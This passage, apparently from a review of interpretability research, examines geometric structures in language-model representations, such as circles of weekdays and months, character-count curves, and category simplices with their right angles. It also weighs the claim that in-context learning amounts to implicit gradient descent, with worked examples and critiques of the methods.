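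Storan and colleagues then reanalysed the activation vectors of 188 stars and constellations in Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. Earlier in 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found a sphere in the representations of these objects. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the components should be *spherical harmonics*, which are wave patterns on a sphere. The slowest three give the objects' positions on the sphere, and faster ones should follow. Five of the seven models had the harmonics in the predicted order. In Mistral, the positions given by the slowest three had an average cosine of 0.92 with the true positions, compared with 0.12 when the researchers shuffled the objects and repeated the search.

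The evidence from text is weaker here. In four star guides totaling 131,000 words, the cosine was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. Storan and colleagues had picked these four from 24 astronomy books because their word counts correlated with angles in the sky, which made some resemblance to a sphere more likely. A Wikipedia sample 130 times as large had no such correlation. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text similar to the star guides would match the model, and a model of this size could easily have been trained on that much.

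If a table has the symmetry, the shape of its embedding follows by algebra. Researchers still have to establish whether real text has the symmetry and whether networks more complicated than word embeddings inherit it.

### Calculating with days and months

A model may use a circle regardless of how the circle arose. Engels and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and a matching set for months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday problems and 143 of 144 month problems correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10, so having the circles is not enough to do the task.

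To intervene, the researchers reduced the activation vectors of the day or month token to five principal components and trained a probe to map these onto a circle. They then moved the point on the circle to a different day or month, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts so that other copies of the original day or month couldn't influence the answer. In early layers, this changed the output almost as much as replacing the whole layer with one from a prompt about the new day or month.

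They measured the effect in *logits*, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. At layer 8 of Mistral, the original answer's logit was on average 2.58 below the new one's, equivalent to odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer. The plane that the sparse autoencoder had found gave a smaller difference, 2.01, but transferred better to other layers. At layer 6 it gave a difference of 2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect there.

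These interventions are good evidence that the plane encodes the day and that later layers use it. They are weaker evidence that the model calculates by moving around the circle, because an experimenter could replace Monday with Thursday in any arrangement of seven distinct points, and later layers could convert the point into another representation before adding.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found such a conversion in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. At the last token of the prompt, the sum forms at layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

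They tested the idea by moving activity between prompts. When they put the part of the activation vector that carries the answer to "6+8=" into a month problem, the model answered February. Conversely, activity from "six months after August" made an ordinary addition prompt produce 14, or sometimes 114. Transfers in this direction gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 percent of cases, and never produced the name of a month. A circle with twelve positions could not do this, because it would give 2 and 14 the same position. Setting 28 neurons in layer 18 to zero reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent. These neurons encode the sum in several repeating cycles suited to base ten, as do some networks trained on modular addition.

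The two studies are compatible if the circle stores which month the question names and other parts of the model do the addition. But Feucht and colleagues examined only one model and did not study how it turns 14 back into February.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously. In Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" lay closer to Monday than "very late on Tuesday" did. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found similar but small shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved a day about as far as clock times did.

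They then gave the model prompts that ended where an hour would come next, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and pushed the weekday's activation vector up to halfway towards the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equal push off the circle, along the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the model represents the time of day mostly outside the circle.

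When prompts were ambiguous between two days, their vectors mostly stayed in line with one of the two and moved towards the centre of the ring, rather than filling the gap between them. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early layer's activity round the ring at a steady speed, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the ring is better understood as seven separate states. Part of this pattern comes from the seven weekday names in the model's vocabulary, though some of it remained when they excluded those names from the output. They also point out that weekdays are already discrete, so colours or other continuous quantities might behave differently.

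### A curve that does some work

The evidence that a model uses a shape is stronger for character counts. Gurnee and colleagues set the count's subspace to zero in an early layer and, for comparison, did the same to random subspaces of equal size. Removing the count's subspace made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break but had little effect on other predictions. They also took a line of 42 characters and replaced the average vector for that count with the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they changed only the six main dimensions.

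They also proposed how the model uses the curve. To see the end of a line coming, it must compare the current count with the usual line width, which it stores on a similar curve. Attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, make such comparisons with inner products. If count and width were each a single number, the product would simply grow with the count and could not signal that the two were close. But if they are angles on a circle, a head can rotate one of them by a fixed amount δ. The inner product is then proportional to

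cos(width angle − count angle − δ),

which is largest when the count is a set distance short of the width.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights perform this rotation on the more complicated curves. Before the rotation, the vectors for counts and widths had a cosine of at most about 0.25. Inside one of these heads, the best-matching pairs had a cosine of almost 1, with the width slightly larger than the count. A randomly chosen head in the same layer had almost no such structure. Several heads use different offsets between count and width, so together they can estimate how many characters remain.

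This account also led to a test. Some of the heads that help with counting also respond to a pair of "@" signs, which marks positions in records of changes to computer code. Inserting the pair into ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction of a new one, which had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion. Most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive pairs were mainly ones found in code, and many of them also drew the heads' attention away from the line break.

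The ripples in the curve are much less specific to counting than the heads are. Gurnee and colleagues took points on a circle, made each similar only to its neighbours, and kept the five leading eigenvectors of the similarity matrix. Ripples appeared, as they did when the team simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracting its neighbours and repelling the others. Packing many ordered points into a few dimensions is enough to produce ripples, whether or not a network counts anything.

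A model may also use only part of a curve for a given operation. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a one-layer attention model to output the largest number so far in a sequence of numbers from 1 to 1,000. The learned vectors formed a curve whose first principal component explained 70 percent of the variance and rose almost steadily with the number.

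Suppose a sequence contains 300 and later 500, and Hindupur and colleagues replace only the first component of the vector for 300 with that of 700. If that component determines which number the model treats as larger, the model should still output 300 after 500 appears. It did so at 40 percent of the relevant positions, and output 700 at fewer than 1 percent. When they instead replaced everything except the first component, the model output 700 in place of 300 at 92 percent of positions, but rarely continued to do so after 500 appeared. Order and identity therefore depended on different parts of the same curve, although the separation was imperfect for numbers close together.

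Hindupur and colleagues' result also adds to the doubts about probes. A linear probe read the number's value with an R² of 0.981, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with the direction that controlled the comparison. They present the model as proof that the two directions can differ, and do not claim that this is generally true of large language models.

The circles of months, the timelines and the maps are best classed as inherited structure, since word counts already contain them and predict many of their details. Their wave-like coordinates, the ripples and much of the success of linear probes are generic consequences of similarity that depends on distance. The heads that compare character count with line width are good candidates for a specific mechanism. Whether models use the circles to do addition with weekdays and months is still open. Engels and colleagues call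 the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, but Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B does the addition without them.

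## Simplices and right angles between concepts

Months and years have an order, and word counts can turn that order into circles and curves. Categories such as mammals and birds have no order, but they belong to a hierarchy: a dog is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed that language models represent categories at the same level of a hierarchy as a simplex, so three make a triangle and four a tetrahedron. They also proposed that the vector for a parent concept, such as "animal", is at right angles to the difference between that vector and the vector for a child concept, such as "mammal".

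This would let a model adjust one level of the hierarchy at a time. Moving an activation vector in the "animal" direction would make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. Park and colleagues reported the pattern for over 900 concepts in the language model Gemma-2B and found similar results in LLaMA-3-8B.

### Angles depend on the coordinates

A language model's final layer produces an activation vector for the text so far. The *unembedding matrix* holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the inner product of its vector with the activation vector. Gemma-2B's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, and each token's vector has 2,048 dimensions.

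Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with the vectors (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). If the activation vector is (1, 2), the first token's logit is 3 + 2 = 5. If we divide the first coordinate of every token vector by 3 and multiply the first coordinate of every activation vector by 3, the first token's logit is still 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5, and the other logits don't change either. But the cosine between the first two token vectors drops from 0.8 to 0. The model behaves identically in both versions, so whether two tokens are at right angles depends on a choice of coordinates that the model's behaviour doesn't determine.

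Park and other colleagues had proposed a choice in 2024. They call two concepts *causally separable* if either can change freely without the other, as a word's gender and its language can. A *causal inner product* is one that puts the directions for such concepts at right angles. To estimate it, they use *whitening*:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ),

where γ(y) is the vector of token y and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of all the token vectors. Whitening subtracts the average vector and then rescales the space so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction. Dividing by 3 in the example did exactly this.

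Whitening pushes token vectors towards right angles because it shrinks the directions that many of them share. In n dimensions, the squared inner product of two whitened tokens averages n over all pairs, and the squared length of a token also averages n. If the tokens have similar lengths, their squared cosines therefore average about 1/n, as they do for random directions. This follows from algebra and holds for almost any unembedding matrix, trained or random, so we can learn about training only from which tokens depart from right angles.

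In many models the vectors are nearly perpendicular even without whitening. Guha (2026) measured this in *Representational Capacity* for the input token vectors of dozens of models. Most of the exceptions were models that use the same matrix to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens, and Gemma 7B was by far the most extreme. In the smaller Gemma-2B, Park and colleagues found that the right angles between parents and differences disappeared when they centred the vectors without whitening them. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) likewise reports that sparse autoencoders found no meaningful features in the unwhitened matrix. Whitening may well be a good choice of coordinates, but we would still not know how much of the resulting pattern comes from training.

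### From word lists to concept vectors

Park and colleagues took their concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They kept 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. The word list for a broader concept includes the words of every concept below it in the hierarchy, so "dog" is on the lists for both "mammal" and "animal".

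An ideal vector for "animal" would have the same inner product with every animal word and an inner product of zero with every other word. If its inner product with "dog" were larger than with "cat", moving in the "animal" direction would also make "dog" more likely relative to "cat". Park and colleagues proved that if such ideal vectors exist for a parent concept and its child, then under a causal inner product the parent's vector is perpendicular to the difference between the two vectors.

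Real token vectors can only approximate this ideal. Park and colleagues therefore used a form of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which a concept's words have a high average and vary little. They set the vector's length to that average. They say the result is similar to averaging the vectors of the concept's words, and that the averages are easier to reason about.

### The same plots from nonsense

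In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to cases where they thought the pattern should not appear. They first used lists of emotion words, expecting the vectors for joy and sadness to point in roughly opposite directions because the emotions are opposites. The plots instead showed right angles much like those for animals. This case is debatable, because words for joy and sadness can follow the same text, such as "She was overcome with", and a model may need to make both more likely at once.

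Their other two cases are harder to dismiss. First, they made up five categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects. These also formed a simplex and showed the right angles. Then they replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random one, as an untrained baseline, and the animal categories still produced both patterns. They concluded that the results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

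Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. In general, k points form a simplex unless one of them lies in the smallest flat space containing the others. In a space with at least k − 1 dimensions, k points drawn at random from any continuous distribution form a simplex with probability 1. Gemma's 2,048-dimensional space can hold a simplex with up to 2,049 corners, and a plot of animal categories needs only a few.

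Park and colleagues argued that a model can set the probability of each category freely only if its concept vectors form a simplex. The reasoning is sound, but finding a simplex does not confirm it, because practically any set of concept vectors forms one.

The words of each category also gather around its corner in the plots, but random categories can show the same pattern if the same words serve both to fit the vectors and to draw the plot. Suppose a category's vector is the average of 100 random token vectors in 2,048 dimensions. Each token contributes a hundredth of the average, which is enough to separate it from tokens outside the category. On a scale where 1 means full membership, tokens in the category score 1 on average and other tokens score 0, both with a standard deviation of about √(100/2,048) = 0.22. The two groups therefore hardly overlap. Probes in high dimensions overfit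 random labels in the same way.

### Bleggs and rubes

The right angles need a different explanation, which Golechha and colleagues illustrated with an invented language. It has six tokens, a to f, whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The researchers called a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes". They also divided the bleggs into three kinds, so that a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". None of these categories has any basis in how the tokens are used.

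The concept vector for "blegg" is the mean (a + b + c)/3, and the one for "lant" is a. Their inner products are

blegg · lant = 1/3 and blegg · blegg = (1 + 1 + 1)/9 = 1/3.

Therefore blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. The parent is exactly perpendicular to the difference between child and parent. The same would be true for any other way of sorting the six tokens into nested categories.

The relation holds only with the mean. Golechha and colleagues used the sum a + b + c, which gives 1 − 3 = −2 instead of 0. Dividing by 3 fixes this and gives the vector the length that Park and colleagues' definition requires. If we subtract the average of all six tokens, as whitening does, the token vectors are no longer quite perpendicular, with cosines of −0.2, but both inner products become 1/6 and still cancel.

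Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and the relation holds only approximately for made-up categories. Park and colleagues derive this approximate version for random vectors in an appendix. In their example, the child category contains "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the parent adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The approximate right angle appears as long as the parent's list includes everything in the child's list.

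### What shuffling the vectors leaves

Park and colleagues added control experiments to the published article after early criticism. The main one shuffles the unembedding vectors among words, so that "dog" might receive the vector of "although". This keeps the vectors and the nested word lists but removes any connection between them. The table compares the original and shuffled vectors over the whole noun hierarchy.

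| Test | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Score of words left out of the fit (1 = full membership) | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Cosine between sibling concepts, such as "bird" and "mammal" | Clearly positive | Near 0 |
| Cosine between parent and child-minus-parent, using all words | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| The same cosine, using a separate 70 percent of the words for each concept | Near 0 | About −0.2 |

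The first two tests clearly distinguish real concepts from meaningless ones. The vector for a real category also fits words that were not used to make it, which could not happen with a list of unrelated objects. Related categories have similar vectors.

With all the words included, shuffled vectors show the same right angles as real ones, as the blegg example predicts. Park and colleagues therefore rely on the last test, in which they drew 70 percent of the words separately for each concept, so that a child concept's sample was no longer fully contained in its parent's. The shuffled vectors then lost their right angles, while the real ones kept them. A cosine of −0.2 is far from zero in so many dimensions. Park and colleagues took the contrast as evidence that the right angles reflect meaning.

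However, the −0.2 comes mostly from the sampling. Suppose the token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and the parent has N words. With complete lists, parent · child and parent · parent both equal 1/N, so their difference is zero. With separate 70 percent samples, parent · child still averages 1/N, but parent · parent rises to 1/(0.7N), because averaging fewer perpendicular vectors gives a longer vector. This makes the difference negative. The cosine is about −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and about −0.19 if it has three times as many.

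Real categories avoid this because their words share a component. Averaging over fewer animal words barely changes that component, so the parent's length stays about the same. The last test therefore detects meaning, but only in the sense that words in a category resemble one another, which the test on left-out words shows more directly.

Averaging also guarantees part of the remaining result. Suppose a parent's words divide equally between two children, whose averages lie at 1 and 3 on some axis. The parent's average is 2, and the products of parent and child-minus-parent are 2 × (1 − 2) = −2 and 2 × (3 − 2) = 2. These sum to zero, as they would for any other vectors split this way. The result can be informative only in how close each child-minus-parent vector comes to a right angle with the parent. In Gemma most do come close, but we would expect this whenever siblings differ from one another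 in directions unrelated to what they share, as they usually will in a high-dimensional space.

Another control compared each child with a randomly chosen parent. The cosine was far from zero, and Park and colleagues concluded that high dimension alone could not explain their right angles. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, gives a formula that undermines this conclusion. If two concept vectors have equal length and a cosine of ρ, the cosine between one of them and the difference is

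−√((1 − ρ)/2).

For perpendicular vectors, this value is −0.71. A random parent gives a value far from zero because unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions.

### An intervention on the last step

Park and colleagues also tested whether moving along a parent's direction affects the contrast between its children. They added a vector of length 1, pointing from "plant" to "animal", to the model's final activation vector. On average, this raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13, but changed those of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. For the direction from "scientist" to "contestant", the average change was 14.42 for contestant words relative to scientist words and −0.15 for a contrast between two kinds of contestant.

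This is weaker evidence than most interventions provide because nothing in the model comes after the changed step. As Park and colleagues point out, the change in the logits is the inner product of the added vector with the difference between two token vectors, whatever the text. One could compute this change from the unembedding matrix without running the model, so the intervention measures the same geometry again.

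The experiment also lacks a shuffled control, and the researchers fitted the directions using the same words on which they measured the effect. Two lists of 200 random tokens would show an average change of about 4.5 for the parent contrast and almost none for a contrast within one list. Overfitting could therefore explain much of the result for plants and animals, depending on how many words were on the lists. With two lists of 50 words, the smallest size allowed, random tokens would give a change of about 9. The change for scientists and contestants is well above 9, so those two categories must differ by more than chance.

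### Hierarchies in word counts

If real categories do better than shuffled ones, their structure needs an explanation. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, traced it to word co-occurrence, which is also the source of the circle of months. In English Wikipedia, words that are close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other, and this tendency falls off roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. For example, "tree" occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism".

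They used this pattern to derive the principal components that a simple word embedding should have. One component should depend only on a word's level in the hierarchy, and the other leading components should split the tree from coarse to fine. In a small tree of organisms, one component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Embeddings built from Wikipedia's word counts followed this order, and so did Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors. Across many trees of 15 words, the match was much closer than for shuffled words, but it was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama.

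Nava and Wyart then built vectors using only the fitted curve of word counts against distance, and applied Park and colleagues' method to them, with separate 70 percent samples. The cosines between parents and differences again clustered near zero, though they varied more than in Gemma. Vectors shuffled across the hierarchy did not show this pattern. So the pattern that survives Park and colleagues' controls also appears in a model that has only pairwise word statistics and cannot predict text.

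Nava and Wyart's study shows that the right angles are not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies. It does not establish that Gemma learned its hierarchy from these counts, because the theory does not cover how transformers learn.

Gangloff tested the relation on mathematical concepts, where definitions settle which concept includes which. Every group is a monoid, but not every monoid is a group. He had a language model write texts about each concept, then applied Park and colleagues' estimator to the activation vectors that two other models produced at the end of each text. A right angle between the parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference would give a cosine of 0. The cosine was −0.67 to −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for unrelated concepts. Here the texts about a child were not also used as texts about its parent, so the method did not force a right angle.

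This was not a direct replication, because Park and colleagues' theory concerns token vectors and the last layer, and they leave the geometry of inner layers as an open question. But Gangloff also found a more general problem, which is that simpler concept vectors, made by averaging activation vectors, reflected how close two mathematical concepts were but not which one included the other. The expected direction held for only 54 to 59 percent of pairs, which was no better than chance. The models did have some of the missing information, since a probe could distinguish true statements about which objects belong to a structure from false ones that were nearly right, but the relation between the concept vectors did not contain it.

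Researchers still use the causal inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), for example, applies it to concepts in two languages. The inner product remains a reasonable way to choose coordinates, as long as researchers compare any right angles they find with those that whitening produces by itself.

The simplices are a generic consequence of having more dimensions than categories. The right angles are an algebraic identity when token vectors are exactly perpendicular and word lists are nested, and a generic consequence when the vectors are only nearly perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues are right about both, but their argument does not cover everything that Park and colleagues found. Gemma's vectors for real categories can be used to identify new members, and the vectors for related categories lie near each other. Neither is true of shuffled vectors. These two properties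 are best classed as inherited structure, since word counts have the same hierarchy. Park and colleagues still take the right angles as a sign that the model encodes semantic hierarchy, but neither their controls nor their intervention shows a specific mechanism that uses the right angles.

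## In-context learning described as gradient descent

Simplices and right angles concern how a model arranges what it knows. One well-known proposal for how a language model uses its prompt is that it trains itself on the examples there by gradient descent, the same procedure its developers used to train it.

The proposal is an attempt to explain *in-context learning*. Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews, each labeled "Positive" or "Negative", followed by an unlabeled one. A large language model can often supply the right label, and usually does better than it would without the examples, even though its weights do not change.

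*Gradient descent* does change a network's weights. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, then moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. *Fine-tuning* is extra training of this kind on examples of a particular task.

### Attention as a weight change

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, in which attention layers carry information between tokens. An attention layer uses three learned matrices to compute a *query*, a *key* and a *value* from each token's activation vector. It takes the inner products of the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, applies a softmax, and uses the results as weights in a sum of the corresponding values.

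*Linear attention* is a simplified version without the softmax. For a query q, keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, its output is Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q), and one can regroup this sum:

Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q.

Each vᵢkᵢᵀ is an *outer product*, a matrix whose rows are kᵢ multiplied by each entry of vᵢ in turn. For example, suppose two tokens have keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) and values (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the query is (2, 1). The inner products of the keys with the query are 2 and 3, so the output is 2 × (2, 1) + 3 × (0, 3) = (4, 11). The two outer products add up to a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (4, 3), and multiplying this matrix by the query also gives (4, 11).

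Gradient descent produces matrices of the same form. Consider a single linear layer that turns an input x into Wx, and a loss that squares the errors. One step of gradient descent on training inputs xᵢ adds Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ to W, where eᵢ is the error on that example (target minus output) times a small number called the learning rate. The layer then responds to a new input q with

Wq + Σ eᵢ(xᵢ · q).

The second term is linear attention with the training inputs as keys and the errors as values. This equivalence is called the *dual form*, and it goes back at least to work by Aizerman and colleagues in 1964.

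In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) applied the equivalence in the opposite direction. They split the attention sum into a part from the example tokens and a part from the rest of the prompt, and regrouped each part into a matrix. The matrix from the rest of the prompt acts as the original weights, and the matrix from the examples acts as a change to them. They called the values of the example tokens "meta-gradients" and concluded that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning.

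However, the two directions are not equally informative. Gradient descent computes errors, so the values in the dual form of a layer trained that way are errors. The values in a transformer processing a prompt need not be, since they are whatever its value matrix produces. The sum in the example above could be written as a weight change even though its numbers were arbitrary. The same would be true in a network with random weights, or for a prompt that contained no examples.

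The derivation also needs linear attention. With a softmax, the weight on each example depends nonlinearly on the query, so no single matrix gives the right output for every query. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism of standard attention may be more complex.

### Comparing prompts with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues also ran experiments on two ordinary GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, using six text-classification datasets. They tested each model without examples, with up to 32 examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on those same examples. Fine-tuning used each example once, in the same order as the prompt, and changed only the matrices that produce keys and values.

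In-context learning worked considerably better than fine-tuning. On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the smaller model classified 70.5 percent correctly without examples, 73.9 percent after fine-tuning and 92.7 percent with examples in the prompt. On MR, another set of film reviews, the figures were 65.9, 73.0 and 89.0 percent. If in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning, its updates must be much more effective than those of ordinary fine-tuning.

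Dai and colleagues concentrated on similarities between in-context learning and fine-tuning. With examples in the prompt, the models got right more than 85 percent of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected. But a method that gets 92.7 percent of SST2 right will also get right most of the cases that any other method corrects. The overlap is more informative on SST5, which has five labels instead of two. With examples in the prompt, the smaller model got only 45 percent of SST5 right, but it got right 67 percent of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected.

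They then measured how the examples changed the output of every attention layer for each test sentence, and how fine-tuning changed it. The cosine between the two changes averaged 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, while the cosine with a random change was almost exactly zero. With examples in the prompt, the models' attention over the test sentence was also more similar to the fine-tuned model's (a similarity of 0.44 in the smaller model) than to the original model's (0.34).

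Random changes are a weak null model here because they are nearly perpendicular to each other, so almost any relation between two changes will make them align more closely than random ones. These two changes came from the same network, examples and test sentence, which could relate them even if the network had learned nothing.

Dai and colleagues also tried to use their account to improve attention. In training, *momentum* adds to each step a sum of earlier steps, in which older steps count less. They similarly added a sum of earlier values to the attention output, with older values counting less, and trained 350-million-parameter models with and without this change. The modified model averaged 54.7 percent on six in-context tasks, compared with 51.9 percent for the standard one. The improvement may have nothing to do with gradient descent, because the added term also gives recent tokens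 more influence, which Dai and colleagues note earlier work had found helpful for language models.

### The scores of untrained networks

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison using the 1.3-billion-parameter model and the same six datasets. They found that the main score can make unrelated changes look similar, because Dai and colleagues had rescaled every attention output to length 1 before calculating how much it had changed.

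Suppose the output without examples is (1, 0, 0). The examples add (0, √3, 0) to it, and fine-tuning adds (0, 0, √3). These changes are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity should be 0. The new outputs are (1, √3, 0) and (1, 0, √3), both of length 2. Rescaling them to length 1 gives (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.87). Subtracting the original output leaves (−0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, 0, 0.87), which have a cosine similarity of 0.25.

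The rescaling shrinks the original component in both outputs, so both seem to have moved away from it. Deutch and colleagues showed that two unrelated random changes of this size score about 1/4 in any high-dimensional space, which is more than the averages that Dai and colleagues reported. The same calculation gives lower scores for smaller changes, such as about 0.15 when each change is as long as the original output. In the actual model, leaving out the rescaling reduced the average score from 0.187 to 0.102.

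The score for attention weights had a different problem. It compared the weights themselves, and the two sets are similar mainly because they start from the same model. Deutch and colleagues instead compared how the weights changed.

They then ran both corrected scores on untrained baselines, one of them fully random and the other with trained vectors for the tokens but random weights in between. Neither network can learn in context. The comparison covered five of the six datasets:

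| Score | Network | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in attention outputs | Trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| | Trained token vectors only | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| | Untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Change in attention weights | Trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | Trained token vectors only | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
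| | Untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

On attention outputs, the untrained network did about as well as the trained one or better on every dataset except CB. This similarity doesn't come from training, so it cannot be evidence that the model learned to fine-tune.

The results for attention weights are more mixed. The trained network scored higher than both baselines on SST2, SST5 and Subj, with a large gap on SST5, but not on MR or CB. Training therefore seems to make the two methods shift attention in more similar ways on some tasks. That could be a sign of implicit gradient descent, but it could also mean that both methods direct attention to the words that matter for the task.

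### Layer causality

Deutch and colleagues also gave a reason why a prompt cannot act exactly as ordinary fine-tuning does. During fine-tuning, the change to a layer's weights depends on the loss at the end of the network, and so on all the layers above it. When a model reads a prompt, information passes only from lower layers to higher ones, so layer 3's output cannot depend on anything that layer 20 computes from the same token. Deutch and colleagues call this restriction *layer causality*.

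"In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited" proposes a version of gradient descent in which, as in in-context learning, no layer's update depends on later layers. The unembedding matrix turns each layer's output into a prediction of the next token, and the error of that prediction changes only that layer's weights. Over six datasets, this raised the average similarity to in-context learning from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention weights.

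Deutch and colleagues treat these results with caution, partly because the new method also took much larger steps. The comparison also lacks a control, because they applied only ordinary fine-tuning to the untrained networks. Layer-by-layer training might raise those networks' scores too.

Other experiments compare the effects of prompts and training data. Shen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the order of examples affects in-context learning but not gradient descent on all the examples at once. Deutch and colleagues reply that this difference disappears if one trains on the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. A 2022 finding by Min and colleagues is harder to reconcile with implicit training. Replacing the labels in a prompt with random ones did not dramatically reduce performance, which suggests that the examples mostly help a model identify a task it has already learned.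 Wei and colleagues later found that large models do learn from switched labels, so whether a model learns from the labels in its prompt may depend on its size.

### A prompt as a rank-one update

A more recent account does not require linear attention. In a transformer, each attention layer passes its output to a *feed-forward network*, which processes every token separately. In *Learning without training* (2025, revised June 2026), Dherin, Munn and colleagues showed that a prompt has the same effect on this network's output as a particular change to its first weight matrix. They suggested that this "may be the reason why LLMs can learn in context".

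Let W be that first matrix. Let a be the attention layer's output for the last token when the model reads only that token, and a′ its output when the model reads the rest of the prompt as well. With the prompt, the feed-forward network computes Wa′. The aim is to find a change ΔW that gives the same result from a alone:

(W + ΔW)a = Wa′.

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves ΔW a = W(a′ − a). One solution is

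ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²,

because multiplying it by a produces aᵀa = ‖a‖², which cancels the denominator. Whatever input this matrix receives, its output is a multiple of the single vector W(a′ − a), so its rank is at most one.

For example, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 1). The difference a′ − a is (0, 1), and ΔW has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). W + ΔW then has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and it sends (1, 0) to (1, 1), as required.

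The same matrix fails for a different last token. Suppose this token gives (0, 1) without the prompt and (1, 1) with it. The updated matrix leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so this token needs a different update, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). A fine-tuned model, by contrast, uses the same new weights for every question.

The derivation requires only that a is not zero. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, make this explicit by writing the formula for any two inputs to the feed-forward network. They also extend it to every token position and every layer, each with its own update. As Dherin and colleagues state, the formula holds for any weights, including random ones. It also holds for any prompt, whether or not the model learns anything from it.

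Dherin and colleagues consider this generality a strength. They suggest that in-context learning depends less on the details of attention than on the ability of ordinary networks to convert changes in their input into changes in their weights. But a formula that applies equally to a trained model and a random one cannot explain why only the trained one learns from examples.

### How many updates would do?

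Other weight changes satisfy the same requirement as the formula. In the example, a ΔW with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) also gives the correct output for (1, 0). The 2026 revision chooses the smallest ΔW that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries. That choice is unique, and it leaves W's effect unchanged on every input perpendicular to a. It is a sensible convention, but the network never changes its weights, so it provides no evidence for one hypothetical change over another.

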